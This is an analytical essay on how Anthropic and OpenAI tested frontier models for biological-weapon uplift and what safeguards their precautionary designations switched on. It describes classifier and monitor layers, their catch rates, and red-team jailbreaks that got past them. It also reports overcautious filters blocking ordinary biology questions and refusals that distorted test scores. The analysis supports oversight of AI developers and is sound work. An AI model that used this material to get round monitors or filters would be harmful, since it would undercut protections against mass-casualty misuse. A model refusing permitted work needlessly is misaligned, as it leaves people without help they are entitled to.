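The trial could hardly have supplied such proof in any case, because no plan could have reached the danger limit unless scores could exceed 100%. The control group scored 25%, so a perfect score of 100% would be only 4 times as high. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, point out that a multiple of 5 would take a score of 125%, and that Anthropic does not specify whether scores can go that high. Anthropic also gives the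 limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but does not define the term. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible value is 0.75, whether the term means the gap between the two groups' scores or, as Ho and Berg suggest, that gap divided by the assisted group's score.

Anthropic took these limits from its analysis of real-world risk and applied them to a written exercise to be cautious about ruling the capability out. That is a reasonable use of the lower limit, but the upper limit had no practical role in this trial.

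### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's evidence for ChatGPT agent was broader in some ways but showed a smaller change from earlier models. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent mainly with o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025 without treating it as High capability in biology.

OpenAI ran four automated question sets:

- On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the agent and o3 with web browsing both scored above 20% at every stage.
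- On 350 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- On 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, the agent had the highest score so far but remained below 42%, the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.
- On multiple-choice questions about knowledge that people usually pick up through experience, every model beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile. None beat 80%, the experts' consensus score.

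OpenAI compared these results with human scores but did not explain which result would have indicated High capability. The comparisons were also sensitive to test conditions. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert, but o3 fell below that median after OpenAI did more to stop it from finding the answers online.

SecureBio's assessment gave the clearest sign that the agent could do something new. Eight of its staff tested a version without refusals and found it roughly level with o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model, so the size of the gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Two of its virologists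 also tested the agent by hand for about ten hours and found that it could handle several connected requests in one interaction and cite obscure publications more accurately.

OpenAI separately asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model without refusals. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist at answering questions but did worse at operating tools. The experts saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns novices, but the experts' strongest findings were about people with more training.

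OpenAI also ran a study with novices, most of them contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with those resources plus ChatGPT agent. The questions were about two known threats, anthrax and the plant toxin abrin.

| Topic | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
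|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. OpenAI then ran a one-sided test of whether the agent's effect was larger than 0.6, and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values this close to 1 are evidence against a large effect.

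The results are not evidence against a smaller gain. The published figures for abrin imply a gain of 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% range from about −3 to +15. The AI agent's effect could have been anything from slightly lowering novices' scores to raising them by about a third.

This study also measured something different from what the High threshold covers, because participants used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on. OpenAI presented the results as a test of those safeguards. A low score might mean that the model could not help, or that the safeguards stopped it from helping. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its trial, which made it a better test of what the model itself could do.

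### GPT-5

Three weeks later, OpenAI reran its main question sets on gpt-5-thinking and found little change. ChatGPT agent still scored best on the protocol questions, and o3 still scored best on the questions about practical knowledge. OpenAI replaced the virology set with a harder version, on which every model beat the median expert score of 22.1%.

OpenAI also added a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote up 52 protocols that they had used themselves, changed details so that the answers would not be online, and wrote three questions about errors in each. OpenAI named an indicative threshold this time, 36.4%, the score of the expert at the 80th percentile in a group of 12. It reported that gpt-5-thinking scored highest of the models, one percentage point ahead of o3.

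SecureBio tested the model again and found it broadly similar to o3. SecureBio ran each question set ten times and compared the model's average scores with those of human experts, who answered questions chosen to match their specialities.

| SecureBio question set | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
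| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

On a long virology design task, versions of the two models that did not refuse requests scored 0.825 and 0.830. On a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline each scored 0.22. The US and UK government testing institutes also assessed GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities, but OpenAI's account of their work covers only the safeguards.

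OpenAI carried over the rest from ChatGPT agent, including the account of how an attacker might proceed and the test results for the systems that monitor conversations. It also cited the novice study, without repeating it, as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous help from many harmless-looking answers. That study involved a different model, and OpenAI had designed it to detect only large effects.

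### Why high scores rarely confirm a crossing

Ho and Berg say that a poor result on a biology test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a strong result is "highly ambiguous". OpenAI later acknowledged the same asymmetry in its governance framework.

This makes the tests useful only while models do badly on them. Once a model that the developer considers safe passes a test, the developer can no longer use that test to clear the next model. Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test "saturated" for this reason. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Both views are defensible, because the test could still show that one model was better than another but could no longer show that a model was below the experts.

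Hands-on skill is the largest gap in the evidence. Someone growing a virus has to notice when a culture looks wrong and know what to do about it, and neither a quiz nor a written plan tests that. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how much such skill matters compared with theory, or how its uplift figures translate into real-world uplift. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate the problem, since expert virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, but they doubt the question can be settled without laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues later ran such a trial, and its results still left a wide range of possible effects.

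Small samples add uncertainty in both directions. Tests with eight to ten people per group, seven experts, or a single specialist in weapon design can detect a large change but not a moderate one. Repeating an automated test many times does not fully solve the problem of small samples. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals mostly reflect how much a model's answers vary on the same questions, so they can be too narrow when there are few questions.

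Low scores can be misleading too, because a model looks safer than it is when testers fail at elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance. During SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds instead of searching at length. Its scores on two question sets fell below o3's. Versions without refusals, which are supposed to show a model's full ability, sometimes did worse than the released ones. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7% with refusals and 42.9% without them. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes an extreme case from cybersecurity, where other researchers retested a Meta model and raised its score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%.

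Developers can rarely use high scores to confirm that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and they can't fully trust low scores. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its protections, because the tests did not rule out that possibility.

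### The comparison with o3

After OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Stein-Perlman observed that it performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, but not o3. When it released o3, OpenAI had written that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman had already argued that o3's results seemed to suggest dangerous capability and that OpenAI had not explained why it thought otherwise.

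His observation holds for most of the automated tests, and it fits GPT-5 even better. It is less accurate for searching and multi-step work, where SecureBio found ChatGPT agent stronger. That strength is the best reason to treat the agent differently, since an attacker would need help with a long project rather than isolated questions. But OpenAI had also tested o3 with web browsing, and better searching does not explain the designation of GPT-5, which SecureBio found broadly similar to o3.

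Expert judgment might also justify the difference. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on the launch, quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that "the risk is very real", based on the company's tests and its experts' assessments. Barak accepted that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI had asked its seven experts to compare the agent with other models they knew, but it did not publish those comparisons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts would have rated o3 much lower.

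OpenAI's official explanation was that its earlier models were already on the cusp, and that recent gains could together carry a model over the threshold even though each might look minor. This is a sound reason not to judge each model only against the one before it, but it does not explain why July was the right time to act rather than April, when o3 was already on the cusp.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", a reason that had little to do with test scores. Anthropic had reasoned similarly after releasing Sonnet 3.7, when it decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them.

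The readiness of OpenAI's safeguards may also help explain why it designated ChatGPT agent but not o3. The company set out its strengthened biological safeguards in June, between the two releases. OpenAI has not said that readiness determined the timing of the designation. If it did, o3 went without one more because of the state of the company's safeguards in April than because of any evidence that o3 was safer.

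Keren Gu, also of OpenAI, described the standard more loosely than the framework does. In a post that *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces, Gu wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if it could significantly lower barriers to misuse before any safety controls, "even if risk isn't certain". A model on the cusp would seem to meet that description, so o3 should have had the designation too. Anthropic's rule would have led to the same result, since a developer can hardly say that a model on the cusp of a threshold is sufficiently far below it.

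## The safeguards a precautionary designation switches on

Anthropic's rule for unresolved cases leads to the same ASL-3 Standard as a confirmed crossing, and OpenAI described its designation of ChatGPT agent as "activating the associated safeguards" for High capability. In 2025 each company built the safeguards for its own models, judged whether they were good enough, and controlled the wording of the standard. This partly supports the claim that a precautionary designation lets developers choose which safeguards count, but most of that freedom comes from how the companies wrote their frameworks, and they would have had it after a confirmed crossing too.

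The claim also treats three kinds of discretion as one. A company has discretion over design when it decides, for example, which questions a filter blocks, over sufficiency when it decides that the filter works well enough for release, and over the standard when it can rewrite the requirements the filter has to meet. Any company that builds safeguards needs some freedom to design them. Letting the company judge its own work is harder to justify, and letting it rewrite the standard shortly before having to meet it is harder still.

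### What each framework demands

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model at ASL-3 was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the half of ASL-3 that deals with misuse, has seven criteria:

1. Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the released system.
2. It builds several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses.
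3. Testers who play the part of attackers, known as red-teamers, show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm.
4. Anthropic finds and fixes successful attacks fast enough that they do not meaningfully add to the danger.
5. It decides in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted risk, and reviews that evidence regularly.
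6. It sets rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and uses other controls to make up the difference.
7. It documents how the model meets these criteria when it runs on a partner company's systems.

None of these criteria requires a particular safeguard. Anthropic also did not specify how many hours of red-teaming to do, what access testers get or what result counts as a pass. In a footnote, it explained that a principled pass mark would depend on other factors, such as how quickly it can respond to successful attacks.

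Anthropic had chosen this approach in October 2024, when it replaced a list of specific safeguards with outcomes to achieve, so that it could adapt its protections as it learned more. At the same time, it published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring, and rapid response to successful attacks. The protections it announced for Claude Opus 4 seven months later follow that plan closely. Anthropic was free to choose its safeguards, but it had published its main choices well before the designation.

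For a model with High capability in biology, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards and security controls that meet its High standard. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework's appendix on the High standard is titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", so the measures in it are examples, and an outsider cannot prove that OpenAI fell short by pointing to one it did not adopt. When OpenAI released this version of the framework, it promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk.

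| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for misuse | Robust to persistent attempts, under seven criteria | High standard: "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Main protections against misuse | Trained refusals, real-time filters for biological weapons, slower monitoring, bug bounty | Trained refusals, two-stage monitors on all traffic, account bans, bug bounty |
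| Standard for theft of weights | "Highly protected" against most attackers | High standard for security controls |
| Main protections against theft | More than 100 new controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval | Access control, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data, monitoring |
| Who decides whether they are enough | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |

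### Anthropic's filters

Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making a weapon takes a long time and often fails, and that a model would mostly contribute through repeated exchanges. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a system's protections, rather than on blocking every widely available fact. An attacker with a trick that works on only one question would still be stuck at the next step. Anthropic worries less about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, since a weakened model gives an attacker little help.

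The main barrier is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and can block an answer. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that classes uses of the model as prohibited, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, or clearly harmless. It then used the constitution to generate artificial examples of each class and trained the classifiers on them.

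Anthropic added other safeguards behind these filters. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards, so they are more accurate but can't stop an answer in time. Anthropic also pays outside researchers bug bounties for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hires specialists to watch public forums and black markets for them. When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers against it within days or weeks, partly by training them on many generated variations of the attack. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

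Anthropic acknowledged that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". Its red-teaming and an early round of the bug bounty had uncovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and it said it had found remedies for them.

The most questionable design choice was to launch with real-time classifiers that covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 is not limited to biology. For chemical weapons, Claude Opus 4 relied on its trained refusals and the other ordinary protections. Anthropic said it was considering extending the classifiers to some of the other threats. Starting with biology made sense because Anthropic's evidence concerned biology, but without chemical tests of its own, the company had little basis for treating the chemical part of the threshold as less urgent.

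A precautionary designation gives a developer more freedom to decide where its strongest filters go, because the developer says only that it cannot rule a capability out and does not specify which part of that capability worries it. If it confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, it would have to identify what the model can do, and critics could then check whether the safeguards cover it.

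### Protecting the weights

The other half of ASL-3, the Security Standard, requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's list of these attackers includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

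For the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are very large files, so a slow enough connection gives the company time to notice a theft. As a hypothetical example, if the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 1 gigabyte an hour, copying them would take about six weeks. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

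Other controls were more conventional. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Company laptops block unapproved software. Anthropic had included versions of both measures in its October 2024 plans.

Anthropic had also said that it expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. At launch the share was 5.2%, and Anthropic counted that as meeting the commitment. Few other parts of the standard include a number that anyone could check.

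### The insider amendment of 14 May 2025

Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic had to protect the weights against almost all its own employees. Version 2.2 of the policy excludes all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised insiders.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone with continuing access to systems that process model weights, or the ability to request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, but a footnote excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its policy updates page.

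Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two thresholds that require the standard:

- For CBRN-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its protections. Anthropic thought that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that the "relatively small number" of employees who could steal the weights did not change the risk much.
- For AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, the main worry is that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

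The day after the release, an outside critic objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights", and a broad reading could include systems that much of the technical staff use. The critic also pointed out that criminal hackers often break in through an employee's account. If Anthropic does not have to withstand a dishonest employee with access, it may not withstand a hacker using that employee's account. Even if would-be terrorists never try to steal a model, someone else might steal one for commercial reasons, and the weights could then spread.

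The objection about spread seems strongest to me for biological weapons. Anthropic's argument depends on how many employees could steal the weights, but one theft is enough if the thief publishes them. Everyone who downloaded the files would then have the model without its filters. Anthropic wrote in its report on the ASL-3 protections that stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its threat model. Jailbreaks may still be the likelier route, as Anthropic believes, but this makes theft by insiders harder to dismiss.

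The objection about hacked accounts is weaker in practice than in theory, because Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to the weights. This rule hinders both dishonest employees and hackers with one stolen account, so Anthropic kept at least one control against the kind of insider its standard no longer covered. However, it could now weaken this protection against insiders and still meet that part of the standard, as long as it remained protected against outside hackers.

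The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic's security met the new wording but not the old. The critic accepted innocent explanations were possible, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Anthropic's published reasons concern the risk and do not explain why it made the change that week.

Anthropic followed a process it had set out in advance. Under that process, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives the company's safety reports. Anthropic must publish the new text before it takes effect, which is how the critic found the amendment. But the same two people propose changes to the standard and decide whether the safeguards meet it. They can also use their own judgment to settle unintended ambiguities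 in the policy until the next update.

Under the policy, Anthropic also "might decide to lower" its own requirements if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards and creates a serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. It did not invoke this clause for the insider amendment.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology concerns models that help novices, but the company also considered a model that helps experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. It said it had put protections in place against both risks before launching ChatGPT agent.

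OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical help on dual-use topics, which could serve either medicine or a weapon. A fast classifier checks all of the system's traffic and passes anything about biology to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse, bans offending accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. Like Anthropic, it runs a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks.

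OpenAI's published tests show why it used more than one layer. On difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant PhDs, training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time. On a separate set of difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. If the two layers failed independently at these rates, about 2% of such attempts would get past both (0.121 × 0.162). The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model's training may also help to get past the monitor, or lower, because OpenAI chose unusually hard cases.

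Outside testers found more weaknesses before the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all of them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses, but concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

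For GPT-5, OpenAI used the same monitors without retesting them. Outside developers could now build products on the model, so a dangerous request might come from one of a developer's users. OpenAI added a way for developers to label their individual users, which lets OpenAI block one user without cutting off the developer. It said it might withdraw access from developers who received repeated harmful requests and refused to use the labels.

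The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which participants made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological information from GPT-5. They produced 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples, found that its monitor would have blocked 58, and judged the other two to be grading errors.

The UK institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found one attack on GPT-5 that got past every layer. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card on launch day. The company argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. Its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

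That finding may well have been right, since OpenAI promises to minimize the risk, not eliminate it. But the framework doesn't limit the number or severity of known weaknesses in a released model. Someone who had the same evidence but no product to launch might have waited for the patch.

### Praise, criticism and a silence about security

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed OpenAI's approach. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised the company for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and using outside testers. Teran also left several questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who get fuller access, and how quickly it could catch someone misusing the system.

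Stein-Perlman, who criticized both companies' biology tests, was less impressed. He considered OpenAI's safeguards moderately robust and, overall, about as good as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. He thought the weakest assumption was that users could not keep jailbreaking the system over a long period. He doubted that bans would stop people who could open several accounts, although OpenAI says it has measures against repeat offenders. He also noted that nobody knew how hard it would be to find new attacks after OpenAI had patched the ones its testers found.

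The two assessments differ less than their tone suggests. Teran was mainly judging OpenAI's decision to act before it had proof, while Stein-Perlman was judging whether the protections would work. A reader could admire the decision and still doubt the protections, and Teran himself left open many of the same issues that Stein-Perlman criticized.

Stein-Perlman's sharper complaint was about security. In the security section of the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI never stated that its controls met the High standard its framework requires. It described access control, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data, monitoring, and dedicated teams to detect intruders. OpenAI repeated this description almost word for word for GPT-5, again without claiming to meet the standard.

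Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI probably believed it was meeting the standard, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to meet it. Even so, an explicit claim would have been useful, because OpenAI would have had to defend it if someone later stole the weights. Anthropic gave outsiders more to check, with a table matching its security measures to each criterion of its standard, though they could not verify that the measures worked.

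Stein-Perlman considers theft of the model weights more dangerous than misuse through the companies' own products, but OpenAI published less about its safeguards against theft than about its safeguards against misuse.

### Redrawing a filter: Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, in 2026, shows how much discretion over safeguard design a company keeps after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's assessments showed the model "could provide significant uplift" to someone seeking a biological weapon, so this was not simply a case of being unable to rule out a capability. But the filters work much like those for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had the same freedom to decide what they block.

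In 2025, Anthropic's classifiers were meant to catch a narrow range of dangerous biological information, but for Fable 5 the company began by blocking almost all questions about biology. The system passes blocked questions to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability. Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad filter let it sell the model for other uses in the meantime.

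Much of the disruption affected biology students, patients and doctors. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had set off the filter and stopped some users' sessions mid-task. The excessive blocking had become a running joke, and one user complained that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules that define dangerous content, consulting internal and external experts, and retraining the classifier. Anthropic reported that the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. The filter still blocks professional work in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. It also blocks some questions that are probably harmless, which Anthropic kept as a safety margin.

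This design change did not require Anthropic to lower its standard. Blocking questions about blood tests does little to stop terrorists, so removing those blocks may reduce safety very little. But the 85% figure measures convenience for users. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use material, but gave no comparable figure for how much of that material gets through. Outsiders could see that the filter interfered less with users, but had to trust Anthropic that it was still as effective.

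### An outside test that changed a safeguard: GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testing can limit a company's discretion in judging whether its safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI's release of its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group tested several versions of the model: one with its normal protections, one with the biological classifiers around the model switched off, and one with no biological safeguards at all. Testing them separately made it possible to see which layer was providing the protection.

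An early version with its classifiers off refused only 2.1% of a set of hazardous requests. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested in the same way had refused all of them. The versions with full protections also refused every request, because the classifiers caught the ones the model did not refuse, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

SecureBio considered the gap important because a user might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and because OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers. In either case the model's own refusals would be the remaining barrier. SecureBio reported the gap to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even with the classifiers off.

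| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It reports its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | It receives updated versions of the model |
| 13 November | It delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI still controlled most of this process. It decided to give SecureBio access and to act on the result, and SecureBio could not stop the release. SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities. SecureBio also asks some of the companies it assesses to pay for the work, which could discourage criticism. In this case, though, it published an unflattering result along with the fix.

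In the Astra test, SecureBio found a shortfall, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguard. With the insider amendment in May 2025, Anthropic instead narrowed what its security had to achieve. No outside evaluator had published a test of that security against the earlier wording, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the amendment covered up a shortfall or only removed a requirement that Anthropic thought unnecessary.

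## Whether the provisional designations were ever confirmed or withdrawn

Anthropic promised further testing of Claude Opus 4, but as of December 2026 it does not seem to have published a conclusion on whether the model crossed the danger threshold. OpenAI does not seem to have published one for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 either, and neither company is known to have lifted the protections. The companies carried the safeguards over to later models, and what the 2025 models could do mattered less as better models replaced them.

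Anthropic came closest to an answer in September 2026, when it judged that a much newer model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. That finding was about a different model and a reworded threshold, so it does not show what Claude Opus 4 could do.

| Release | Model | Status in biology | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Open | No published finding |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Open | No "definitive evidence" |
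| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Open | Same reasoning as ChatGPT agent |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Inherited | Treated like GPT-5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Inherited | Treated like the rest of the GPT-5 series |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High | OpenAI still called the designation precautionary two months later |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Found to be over, with some uncertainty | Judged against Anthropic's new threshold |
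| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Open | Three of four tests above OpenAI's trigger scores |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Safeguards continued | Released with strong biology safeguards |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Rated High | The rating alone does not show whether OpenAI confirmed the capability |

### No verdict on Claude Opus 4

The page where Anthropic logs changes to its policy has no entry, from the launch of Claude Opus 4 to the end of May 2026, on whether that model crossed CBRN-3. This is the obvious place for such a finding, since Anthropic uses the page for more than new versions of the policy. It admitted there in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and announced in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an AI research threshold. Anthropic could have recorded a finding elsewhere, but it would be strange for the log to omit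 a decision to confirm or lift the company's first ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic had little to gain from settling the question. Its newer models needed the same filters, so removing them from one older model would have saved little. The 2025 rule's burden of proof would also have made it hard to clear the model.

### How OpenAI's precaution became routine

In August 2025, OpenAI explained its decision to treat GPT-5 as High by citing the lack of definitive evidence. Three months later, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a coding model, gave the decision one sentence at the start of its biology section. It said OpenAI was treating the model as High "as we did for GPT-5" and would continue to apply the same safeguards. The section doesn't mention the lack of definitive evidence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published in December, has nearly the same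 sentence but cites "other models in the GPT-5 series".

OpenAI kept running its biology tests, but the results were as mixed as before. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every long-form question about biological threats, so its score on that set did not measure what it knew. On the questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it scored 77%, just short of the experts' 80%, which it passed if OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Every model remained below the median expert on questions about errors in published protocols. In December, GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score so far on virology but scored four percentage points lower than its predecessor on practical knowledge.

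OpenAI's decision to carry the designation over to newer models was reasonable. If it could not rule out the capability in GPT-5, it had no good reason to assume that a newer model built for longer and harder tasks lacked it. But this practice also allowed the company to release one model after another without revisiting whether the capability was actually present.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced three models that the company was "treating" as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI used that word even for cybersecurity, where it had already classified GPT-5.5 as High based on its test results, so readers have to look at the reasons OpenAI gives to tell whether a designation is a precaution or a finding.

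### GPT-6 Astra: higher scores, same status

OpenAI gave those reasons in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company suspects that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially the practical know-how that people rarely write down. OpenAI ran four written tests of that know-how, each with a trigger score.

| Test | Trigger score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
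|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four trigger scores, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". These scores were stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI had raised its virology baseline from a typical expert to roughly the 80th percentile of experts, and Astra still passed easily.

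Astra passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI believes that two of those three, the practical-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may have become too easy to be informative, and it is considering retiring both. Astra passed one of the remaining two tests and failed the other.

The practical-knowledge result also depends on OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit. Astra's 63.3% is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, and the adjusted 90% to 54, so the difference comes from 16 questions that it did not fully answer. It needed to get 10 of those right to reach the trigger. Since it got 38 of the other 44 right, it probably could have done so if it had been willing to answer. OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training rather than new ability.

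SecureBio also tested Astra on its Virology Capabilities Test. Astra scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen. GPT-5 had scored 41.4% a year earlier, but the comparison is approximate because SecureBio left out the questions Astra refused. Astra did about the same as or worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on two other question sets.

OpenAI also wrote that laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion", but did not specify in which direction. A clear gain for novices would confirm the designation, while convincing evidence of no gain could justify withdrawing it.

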